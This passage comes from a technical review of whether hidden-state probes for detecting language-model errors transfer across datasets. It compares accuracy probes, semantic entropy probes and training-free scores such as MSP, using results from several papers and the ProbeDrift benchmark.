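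Mahaut and colleagues then tested the statement probes on PopQA, rewritten as equal numbers of true and false statements of the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]". AUPRC dropped least for Falcon 40B Instruct, from 0.96 to 0.81, and most for Mistral 7B, from 0.93 to 0.62. The same probes, trained only on English, scored 0.73 to 0.91 on French translations of the original statements and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish ones. Mahaut and colleagues call the PopQA result substantial generalisation. It is clearly better than guessing, but they compare it with the probes' earlier scores, so a training-free score might have done better on the rewritten questions.

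Liu, Pan and colleagues did make that comparison, and they report robust transfer. Their estimator is a random forest that takes hidden states, token probabilities and entropies as input. They trained it on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and tested it on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage, and the other way round:

| Model | Test data | AUROC, trained on the same dataset | AUROC, trained on the other dataset | AUROC, best training-free score |
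|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 7B | CoQA | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.881 | 0.773 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | CoQA | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.603 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | CoQA | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.716 |

The losses are small, at most 0.044, but they remove most of the estimator's advantage on Gemma 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. On those models, its lead over the best training-free score is 0.02 to 0.05 in distribution and at most 0.01 after transfer. The estimator keeps a large lead only on LLaMA-2 7B, where the training-free scores are unusually poor. The comparison somewhat understates the estimator's practical advantage, because the last column uses the best training-free score for each dataset, and a user could not know in advance which score that would be.

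Transfer was easier within MMLU. When Liu, Pan and colleagues trained the estimator on 40 of the subjects and tested it on the other 17, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by at most 0.025 and remained 0.006 to 0.083 above that of the best training-free score. The estimator also receives token probabilities and entropies, so neither test shows how much of the transfer came from the hidden states.

### Ten datasets tested against one another

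Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, covered many more kinds of task. They used ten datasets and tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without instruction tuning. The models wrote free-form answers, and Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, probing there instead of at the last token of the whole reply raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

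The main training-free rival was the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. These are the results for Mistral 7B Instruct, with the probe trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Dataset | What the model has to do | AUROC, probe | AUROC, lowest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | recall facts | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | recall and combine facts | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | name the actor who played a role | 0.81 | 0.74 |
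| HotpotQA with passages | combine facts from a text | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with passages | find an answer in a text | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Math | solve word problems | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | classify film reviews | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Winobias | work out whom a pronoun means, against stereotype in some cases | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | work out what a pronoun means | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| MNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 |

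The probe scores highest in every comparison here, but its lead on factual recall depends on the model and the method it is compared with. For the versions without instruction tuning, the lowest token probability in the exact answer did as well on TriviaQA as the probe. It scored 0.85 against the probe's 0.84 for Mistral 7B, and both scored 0.82 for Llama 3 8B.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each dataset's probes on the other datasets, using target labels in two ways that favoured the probes. They chose the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset, and they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value. A probe that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.30 therefore counted as 0.70, although someone without target labels would not know to reverse it.

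Even with this help, the transferred probes rarely beat the lowest logit. Most scored above 0.5, which by itself would suggest a common signal. But Orgad and colleagues argue that the probes were probably picking up information already in the output logits, and that earlier reports may therefore have overstated transfer.

Probes did transfer among tasks that need similar skills, such as factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI). The common-sense result is easier to achieve, because the lowest logit is close to guessing on all three datasets and a probe can beat it with a modest AUROC. On TriviaQA, a probe would need an AUROC above 0.75 to beat the lowest logit. Orgad and colleagues could not explain why transfer between TriviaQA and Math was asymmetric.

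A much smaller change can also hurt a probe. Azizian and colleagues report that when Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and tested the probes on negated statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%, although the subject matter was the same. The probes may have learned how strongly two things are associated. Such a probe would rate both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated. Azizian and colleagues add that Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, improved transfer by training on statements together with their negations, though results on other datasets remained well short of ideal.

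### The angle between two probes

Azizian and colleagues tried to explain the failures by comparing the probes themselves. They trained linear probes on seven datasets: Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biology), and SVAMP and GSM8K (word problems in mathematics). The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the patterns were similar for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If θ_A and θ_B are the weight vectors of two probes, their *cosine similarity* is

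cos(θ_A, θ_B) = (θ_A · θ_B) / (‖θ_A‖ ‖θ_B‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For most pairs of datasets it was below 0.5. TriviaQA and Natural Questions had the highest similarity, above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, similarity correlated with transfer at r = 0.59. Azizian and colleagues treat the angle between the vectors as the cause of the transfer failures, but similarity explains only 35% of the variance in transfer.

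They also trained *sparse probes*, which add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so the remaining weights show which dimensions of the hidden state a probe uses. These probes performed about as well as ordinary ones. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of the dimensions they used, while most pairs shared less than 15%.

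Low overlap between the dimensions that sparse probes use for different tasks is weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks, because two probes can use different dimensions even when they learn the same task. Many dimensions carry nearly the same information, and a sparse probe may keep any of them. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ranked dimensions by weight on five subsets of the same data, and only four of the top 20 were common to all five.

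The more telling experiments combined tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, and AUROC dropped substantially for every held-out dataset compared with a probe trained on it. A more complex estimator, with 16 small networks and a learned rule for choosing among them, did no better than the linear probe. They then asked whether the right direction for the seventh task could be a mixture of the other six:

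θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

A mixture of the six fixed probes did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, even though the mixture's weights α were chosen using labels from that task. At least part of the seventh task's signal therefore lay outside the span of the six probes.

Yet a probe trained on all seven datasets together performed nearly as well as the seven dedicated probes, and so did the sum of the dedicated probes' weight vectors. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the directions are nearly at right angles, since overlapping directions would interfere when added. It also means that a single hyperplane can separate right from wrong answers on seven quite different tasks if all seven are in the training data.

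Poor transfer also makes a cautious threshold less reliable for limiting errors. Azizian and colleagues set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled calibration answers to limit the share of wrong answers the probe accepts. They chose a limit of 30%, which is guaranteed only if new answers resemble the calibration answers. On held-out tasks, the standard method accepted 25% of wrong answers on average, but the 80th percentile across test tasks and repetitions was 47%. A variant designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9% and the 80th percentile to 23%, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers.

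Lee and colleagues instead measured angles between *mean-shift* directions, each computed by subtracting the average hidden state of factual responses from that of hallucinated ones. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this direction alone gave an in-distribution AUROC of 0.834 for detecting hallucinations, and removing it reduced detection to chance. The directions had an average absolute cosine of only 0.12 between TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories.

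Their transfer results were correspondingly poor. Even after adaptation with 500 labelled examples from the target dataset, Mistral 7B's probes averaged an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset. The adapted probes improved on chance by less than half as much as the in-distribution probes did.

Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. They cite the high cosine similarity between the directions from the two halves of TruthfulQA as evidence that formatting and other dataset quirks don't explain the differences. But the two halves share a format and a method of construction as well as a type of error, so dataset quirks would produce the same pattern.

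All these hidden states came from ready-made responses that the models only read. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA examples, Lee and colleagues applied the mean-shift direction from ready-made responses to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written. AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and this direction had a cosine of −0.095 with the mean-shift direction from the model's own answers. This small pilot suggests that recognising false statements and recognising the model's own errors may require different probes, even on the same dataset. Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and Mahaut and colleagues' statement tests used only statements that the models had not written.

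### Training on 41 datasets

The best evidence for a common direction comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They suspected that earlier probes had failed because each was trained on only one or a few datasets and had fitted features peculiar to them. They grouped 49 datasets into 17 tasks. They trained on 14 of the tasks (41 datasets), using up to 800 examples from each dataset, and tested on the other three (eight datasets), which were short-answer questions without a passage, summarisation and sentence completion.

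Every dataset had correct and incorrect answers. Where it offered no wrong options, Liu, Chen and colleagues mostly had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write convincing false answers. They took the outputs of individual attention heads instead of whole hidden states, and kept the heads that best predicted correctness on validation examples from the training tasks. On these features they fitted a logistic regression and a *mass-mean probe*, which uses the difference between the average correct and the average incorrect example, like the mean shift above. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2 7B Chat, where guessing would score about 50:

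| Method | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the eight datasets | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Probability of the answer | 56.0 | not reported | 60.9 |

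The last two rows are baselines without a trained probe, although their prompts included worked examples and the probability threshold was set using labelled data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA easily beats them on TruthfulQA but does little better than guessing elsewhere. Training on 41 datasets raises accuracy on the same eight test datasets by 15 to 20 points and puts both probes ahead of the baselines.

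Accuracy generally rose as Liu, Chen and colleagues added training tasks. The number of examples mattered much less, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. But the method also needs 100 labeled validation examples per dataset to choose attention heads. Fine-tuning gained the most from more tasks. It did worse than the probes when trained on one task but far better when trained on many.

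The probe's lead over the baselines varied a lot between models. For Mistral 7B, the mass-mean probe reached 77.1%, almost 13 points above the better baseline. For LLaMA-2 13B Chat, it reached 73.9%, only 1.2 points above asking the model, and the logistic regression probe was marginally below that baseline.

Measuring performance by accuracy also favors the probes over the probability baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues set the baseline's threshold on other tasks, where answers may have very different typical probabilities. When they took the threshold and the worked examples from the target dataset, the baseline's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.5%. Some of its deficit on new tasks may therefore come from a misplaced threshold rather than a poor ranking. AUROC, which Orgad and colleagues used, does not depend on a threshold.

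### How both findings can be true

The results for and against a common direction conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the two groups compare transferred probes with different alternatives. Azizian and colleagues found that a transferred probe does much worse than one trained on the target task, while Liu, Chen and colleagues found that it does better than guessing and simple baselines. Liu, Chen and colleagues' results also show the gap that Azizian and colleagues describe. Their logistic regression probe scored 69.2% on new tasks, but 79.1% once the training data included the test datasets.

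The best probes for two tasks can be at right angles and still rely on a shared feature. Suppose, for illustration, that hidden states have only two dimensions. On task A, the average correct answer lies 1.41 units to the right of the average incorrect answer and 1.41 units above it. On task B, it lies 1.41 units to the right and 1.41 units below. Around these averages, both coordinates vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe for A then has weights (0.71, 0.71) and the best for B has (0.71, −0.71). Their cosine is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, even though both give the horizontal coordinate the same positive weight.

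The AUROC of any direction is Φ(m/√2), where m is the distance between the two averages along that direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Probe direction | m on task A | AUROC on task A | m on task B | AUROC on task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A: (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trained on B: (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Horizontal: (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

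Each single-task probe is useless on the other task, as in the experiments that train on one dataset. The horizontal direction works on both tasks, but less well on each than the probe trained for that task.

Two tasks always allow such a compromise unless their directions are exactly opposite. A probe's success on every training task, as in Azizian and colleagues' seven-dataset probe, is therefore not evidence that the model has a common signal. On a third task where correct answers lay up and to the left, the horizontal direction would have an AUROC of 0.16. Only tests on held-out tasks can show whether the compromise reflects a general signal.

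With more dimensions, averaging over many tasks can bring out a weak common part. Suppose that every pair of tasks has a cosine of 0.12, the average size that Lee and colleagues found, and that a dedicated probe has an AUROC of 0.93. If all tasks have equally strong signals and the noise is the same in every direction, the average direction of n training tasks has this cosine with the direction of a new task:

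0.12 / √(0.12 + 0.88/n)

The AUROC on the new task is then 0.57 with one training task, 0.63 with six and 0.68 with 41, and it cannot exceed 0.70. This reproduces the main pattern on both sides of the dispute, in which probes trained on one dataset barely transfer, adding datasets helps, and a dedicated probe stays far ahead. But the calculation assumes that the common parts all point the same way. Lee and colleagues report only absolute cosines, so some pairs of tasks may point in opposing directions, in which case the common part would shrink or disappear.

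A weak common direction would also be of little practical use if it added nothing to the token probabilities, as Orgad and colleagues suspect. Experiments so far have not settled this. Orgad and colleagues used AUROC to compare probes with a logit score on the models' own answers, but they trained each probe on a single dataset. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on many datasets, but they tested on ready-made answers and measured accuracy rather than AUROC.

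## Probes trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness

If correct answers look different in the hidden states from one task to the next, a probe may transfer better when trained on a target other than correctness. Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy. Such a probe is fitted to labels, like an accuracy probe, but the labels come from how much the model's own sampled answers disagree, which places it between supervised and training-free estimators. Once trained, it needs only one hidden state and no extra samples.

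### From ten samples to one hidden state

The training procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question greedily, taking the most likely token each time, and the researchers store one of its hidden states.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, a setting that lets less likely tokens through.
3. From the ten answers, the researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy H.
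4. A threshold γ splits the training questions into those with high and low entropy.
5. A logistic regression learns to predict from the stored hidden state whether the entropy is high.

The threshold is the value of γ that minimises the squared distances of the entropies from the mean of their own group:

Σ_{H < γ} (H − mean_low)² + Σ_{H ≥ γ} (H − mean_high)²

Suppose eight questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 1.61, 1.83 and 2.30. Splitting them into a low and a high group of four gives a sum of squared deviations from the group means of 1.59. Moving 0.67 into the low group reduces the sum to 0.61, the smallest of any split, so the threshold falls between 0.67 and 1.61.

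The probe outputs the probability that the semantic entropy is high, and users treat a high value as a warning that the answer may be wrong. In the short-answer experiments, Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training questions, which required sampling 20,000 answers, but this sampling is done only once. The probes predicted the high and low entropy labels with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question.

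### Level in distribution, ahead on unseen datasets

Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open (a version of Natural Questions without passages). Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers, and Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B answered in full sentences. Both kinds of probe were trained on the same number of examples and judged by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

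In distribution, accuracy probes and semantic entropy probes performed about equally well. The difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of the semantic entropy probes (one point is 0.01), and each kind was ahead in three of the six settings. On unseen datasets, the semantic entropy probes led in all six settings. Their average lead was 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2 7B and 6.2 for Llama-3 70B. For Llama-2 70B, it was 7.9 points in one answer format and 2.2 in the other. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples beat both kinds of probe but required about ten times as much computation.

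The paper describes the test on unseen datasets inconsistently. The main text and appendix say that each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three, but the captions of two layer-by-layer plots say that probes were trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. The appendix says its procedure applies to the tables and bar charts, so the leads of 2.2 to 10.5 points come from training on a single dataset. The paper doesn't specify which procedure was used for the two plots.

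Accuracy probes are weakest when trained on a single dataset. Liu, Chen and colleagues' correctness probes transferred much better after training on many datasets, so varied training data might close much of the gap between accuracy probes and semantic entropy probes, although semantic entropy probes could benefit from it too.

The two kinds of probe also used different layers, which Kossen and colleagues chose by in-distribution performance. For Mistral 7B, the semantic entropy probe used the last five of 32 layers and the accuracy probe used layers 12 to 16. Some of the semantic entropy probe's advantage could therefore come from later layers transferring better. But for Llama-2 70B, both probes used nearly the same late layers, and the semantic entropy probe still performed better in both formats.

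Semantic entropy probes don't need correctness labels, so a developer who has questions from the target data but no reference answers can also avoid the shift by sampling the model on those questions and training the probe on the results. The in-distribution results then apply, and in those the semantic entropy probe roughly matched an accuracy probe trained on labelled target data. Kossen and colleagues also suggest training on large amounts of unlabelled text, but they didn't try it.

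### Why the lead appears only on new data

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. The first is that semantic entropy should be easier to predict from hidden states because uncertainty is internal to the model, while correctness depends on external facts and on labels that may be noisy. They support this by showing that, in distribution, their probes had a clearly higher AUROC for predicting high or low entropy than accuracy probes had for predicting correctness. The second is that accuracy probes pick up cues specific to the training dataset, such as a subject area in which the model is usually right.

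The first explanation does not easily account for the in-distribution results. If semantic entropy were simply a better target, the probe trained on it should also have outperformed the accuracy probes on familiar data, and it did not. The explanation could still fit these results if semantic entropy is easier to predict and this makes up for its being only a proxy for correctness. Even then, we would need the second explanation to account for what happens to the accuracy probes when the data change.

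Results on BioASQ also weaken the evidence that semantic entropy is easier to predict than correctness, because the probes may be using a shortcut. Llama-2 7B's semantic entropy probes reached very high AUROCs there even from early layers, which Kossen and colleagues attributed to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions. Ten replies to such a question usually have at most two meanings, which limits the entropy to 0.69, compared with 2.30 for ten different meanings. A probe can therefore predict low entropy by recognising the form of the question, without using any information about what the model knows.

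The same finding shows that semantic entropy probes also learn dataset cues. Their cues may transfer better than those of correctness probes, because a question with few possible answers tends to produce low entropy in any dataset, while the subjects a model is weak in may differ between datasets. The layer-by-layer results for Llama-2 7B fit this explanation, since the semantic entropy probes' lead on unseen data was particularly large when BioASQ was the target. A probe that had learned how many answers a question allows could do well there if the model got more of the yes-or-no questions right, as it would even by guessing.

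To rule out spurious cues, Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama-2 7B the TriviaQA questions with a passage from which the answer was easy to find. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Without the passages, the probe's estimates of the probability of high entropy had clustered around 0.9. With them, the estimates fell, although the probe's training data included no questions with passages. The questions were the same in both conditions, so their subject and form cannot explain the drop.

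That is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the question. It does not show that the probe detects uncertainty, because adding any long passage also changes the hidden states. Testing an irrelevant passage of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment also does not favour entropy over correctness as a training target, since Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), trained on correctness, also rose when they supplied a relevant article. The starting accuracy of 26% is odd too, because the paper's appendix gives 64.8% for short answers from the same model on the same dataset. The lower baseline leaves much more room for a passage to help.

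*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for the second explanation. It compares 19 kinds of input for probes trained to predict correctness, using seven datasets. Raw hidden states were among the best inputs in distribution but lost much of their advantage on other tasks. Larger, nonlinear probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, as one would expect if they used their extra capacity to fit patterns peculiar to the training data.

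Srey and colleagues also found support for the point about noisy labels. They trained probes for Qwen-3-8B on labels from a word-overlap measure, an automatic consistency scorer and a language model judge, and the judge's labels gave the highest AUROC throughout. Kossen and colleagues had used word overlap to grade the short answers, so poor labels may have reduced the performance of their accuracy probes. If so, better labels would close part of the gap even if the probes were still trained to predict correctness.

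### Retests on newer models

Two papers from 2026 repeated the in-distribution comparison on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used four models and 1,000 questions per dataset, of which 150 were for testing. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, used seven models, with 4,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. Both had a language model judge correctness, and both read the hidden state just before the answer began. The table shows average AUROCs:

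| Test data | Models | Semantic entropy probe | Accuracy probe | Sampled semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.804 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7 | 0.628 | 0.679 | 0.663 |

The accuracy probe beats the semantic entropy probe by 1 to 6 points in four of the five rows and ties it in the other, so the original finding of rough equality seems to slightly overstate how well semantic entropy probes compare. The judge's labels may be part of the reason. The smaller study had only 150 test questions, so its results for single models are uncertain by about 2 to 6 points, but the larger study found the same pattern. Sampled semantic entropy beats the probe trained to predict it in every row, as it did in 2024, though the accuracy probe beats both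 on MMLU. In a harsher test, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that semantic entropy probes performed near chance on most of six datasets.

The two probes also carry partly different information. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to both scores, and on TriviaQA the combination beat each probe alone for all four models, with an average AUROC of 0.82. The combination needs no extra samples at test time, but it brings back the need for correctness labels.

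Neither paper tested semantic entropy probes on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, so the retests add no evidence about the transfer advantage that Kossen and colleagues reported. The closest new evidence comes from a related method by Phillips, Wu and colleagues, who trained a small network to predict, from the question's hidden state, how the meanings of 32 sampled answers would be distributed. They used the spread of the predicted distribution as the score. Networks trained on TriviaQA and tested on MMLU, or the reverse, lost 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC. The average on MMLU was only 0.623 before any such loss, so losing 0.04 there would remove about a third of the margin over guessing.

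### Errors with low entropy

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to assign low uncertainty to a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose that all of a model's correct answers have zero entropy, and so do 40% of its wrong ones. Sampled semantic entropy ranks the other 60% of errors above every correct answer but ties the repeated errors with the correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80. A probe that reproduced the entropy exactly would also score 0.80, however much training data it had. An accuracy probe doesn't have this limit, because its labels mark the repeated mistakes as wrong.

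How much error detection suffers from targeting semantic entropy instead of correctness depends on the dataset and the model. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for sampled semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. On TriviaQA, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B gave many wrong answers with near-zero entropy. The accuracy probe often assigned these answers a higher risk, and it scored 0.888 overall, compared with 0.844 for sampled entropy and 0.779 for the semantic entropy probe.

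For Llama 3.2 3B, the problem was instead that the semantic entropy probe failed to recover a good target from the hidden state. Sampled entropy did better than the accuracy probe (0.884 against 0.813), but the semantic entropy probe reached only 0.723.

A probe may not reproduce the blind spot exactly, because it gives each question a continuous score. Two questions with zero measured entropy can still get different scores if one resembles questions on which the model's answers vary. Phillips, Wu and colleagues use this argument to explain why their network beat the measured spread of the 32 samples on TriviaQA for four of seven models by AUROC, and for all seven by the area under the precision-recall curve. On average, semantic entropy probes have not outperformed sampled semantic entropy, so any benefit from this smoothing has been smaller than the loss from predicting entropy from a single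 hidden state.

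## Probes tested at five distances from their training data

The experiments described so far differ in model, features, datasets and baseline, so any of these could explain why two papers disagree. Stacey and colleagues built a test called ProbeDrift to separate these factors. They trained over 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with 1,800 labelled answers (the findings were similar with two or four times as many). For each test set, they kept the questions fixed and used training data that was progressively less similar to them.

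### Five training sets for every test set

Three of the six test sets have answers of about two words: TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The other three have answers of 21 to 54 words on average. These are PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research, and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The training data for two of the test sets were:

| Setting | Training data for a test on TriviaQA | Training data for a test on XSum |
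|---|---|---|
| In distribution | TriviaQA | XSum |
| Leave-one-out | nine other datasets, 200 answers each | nine other datasets, 200 answers each |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (medical questions) | SamSum (summaries of chats) |
| Several datasets, different task | three summary datasets, 600 answers each | six question-answering datasets, 300 answers each |
| One dataset, different task | SamSum | MedQUAD |

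Stacey and colleagues order these settings by increasing distance, but the order is only approximate. MedQUAD shares a task with TriviaQA, but its answers are long, so for a probe trained on it, both answer length and subject change. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the settings mix changes in subject, answer length, variety and difficulty.

The training labels came from AlignScore, a small language model fine-tuned to judge whether one text is consistent with another. It compares each answer with the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1.

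### A small lead to gain on short answers and a large one to lose

The table gives PRR on Llama, averaged over the three short-answer test sets. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's small network, which here reads hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. The attention head is a version of an estimator that Shelmanov and colleagues designed for single claims and Stacey and colleagues applied to whole answers. The hybrid, which combines MSP with a trained score, comes from *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025).

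| Method | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention head, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Hybrid (HUQ-SATMD) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
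| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

MSP has the same score in every column because it uses no training data and the test answers stay the same. Middle-layer SAPLMA beats it by 0.06 in distribution but trails it by 0.11 in the leave-one-out test and by 0.22 to 0.31 in the other three settings. The two-layer attention head is level with SAPLMA in the first column but scores −0.36 in the last, far below chance.

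Trained estimators offered even less improvement on Gemma, where MSP scored 0.64, middle-layer SAPLMA only 0.58 in distribution, and the best purely trained estimator 0.66. For short answers, replacing MSP with a probe could therefore raise PRR by a few hundredths if the data stay the same, but lower it by several tenths if they change.

In the leave-one-out test on Llama, the hybrid scored 0.59 and beat MSP by 0.02. This is the only out-of-distribution result on short answers, for either model, in which a method from earlier work beat MSP. The lead disappears when Stacey and colleagues grade the same test answers by word overlap (0.60 against 0.63 for MSP) or exact match (0.66 against 0.69). On Gemma, the hybrid trailed MSP by 0.05.

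Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the extreme ones are the least reliable. Last-layer SAPLMA trained on summaries scored −0.33 on SciQ in one run but averaged −0.02 over five. Averaging over datasets reduces the noise. For middle-layer SAPLMA averaged over three datasets, the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 in the leave-one-out test and 0.05 after training on a different task, so chance does not explain losses of 0.2 or more.

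The choice of training-free score matters as much as the choice of probe. Stacey and colleagues compared nine training-free scores, and MSP did best on short answers across the two models combined. On Llama, semantic entropy averaged 0.51 and perplexity 0.45. Perplexity's average was low mainly because it scored only 0.20 on SciQ, where MSP scored 0.58. If perplexity had been the only baseline, middle-layer SAPLMA would have seemed to do about as well as training-free scoring in the leave-one-out test, with 0.46 against 0.45.

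### No usable score for long answers on new data

On the long-answer datasets, middle-layer SAPLMA scored 0.32 in distribution on both models. Out of distribution, it scored 0.03 to 0.12 on Llama and −0.05 to 0.10 on Gemma, and no other trained method did noticeably better. MSP scored even lower, at −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. The best of the nine training-free scores, which measure agreement among sampled answers, averaged only 0.10 on Llama and 0.07 on Gemma.

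For long answers, only a supervised estimator worked, and it worked only on data similar to its training data.

To see what had gone wrong, Stacey and colleagues made the projection plots of Llama's hidden states mentioned earlier, in which better and worse TriviaQA answers drift together as the training data move away. They used *partial least squares*, a method that looks for directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with the AlignScore grades of the training answers. With only two directions, it works like a heavily simplified linear probe. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual grades gives numbers to go with the plots:

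| Test data | Trained in distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

PubMedQA is the most informative row. The projection fitted its leave-one-out training data better than it fitted PubMedQA's own training data, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.38, but the strong pattern it found in the leave-one-out data did not apply to PubMedQA's test answers, where the correlation was near zero. PubMedQA's hidden states did contain information about the grades, as the in-distribution correlation of 0.35 shows. The near-zero correlations suggest that the directions learned on other data were mostly unrelated to answer quality on PubMedQA, rather than reversed. On TriviaQA, moving from leave-one-out training to summaries did not lower the correlation further, although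 the plots give the impression that it did.

### Design choices whose effect appears only on new data

Stacey and colleagues next varied one part of the probe at a time, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA as test sets. These are average PRRs for SAPLMA over six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters:

| What the probe reads | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
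| Middle layer, average of the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average of the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

In distribution, the three versions are within 0.04 of one another, so held-out source data would give a developer little reason to prefer any of them. When trained on a different task, the first version keeps a modest signal, while the other two lose most of theirs. Qwen-2.5-3B was the only exception among the six models, as layers somewhat past the middle worked better for it.

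One plausible reason the last layer does poorly is that it prepares the choice of the next token, so its hidden states carry more detail about wording and format. Averaging over tokens may help because a single token's state also reflects its position and the word it represents. In line with this, a token drawn at random from the answer did far worse than the last token in distribution (0.42 against 0.57, averaged over Llama and Gemma) but about as well on new data. Any extra information in the last token was therefore specific to the source data.

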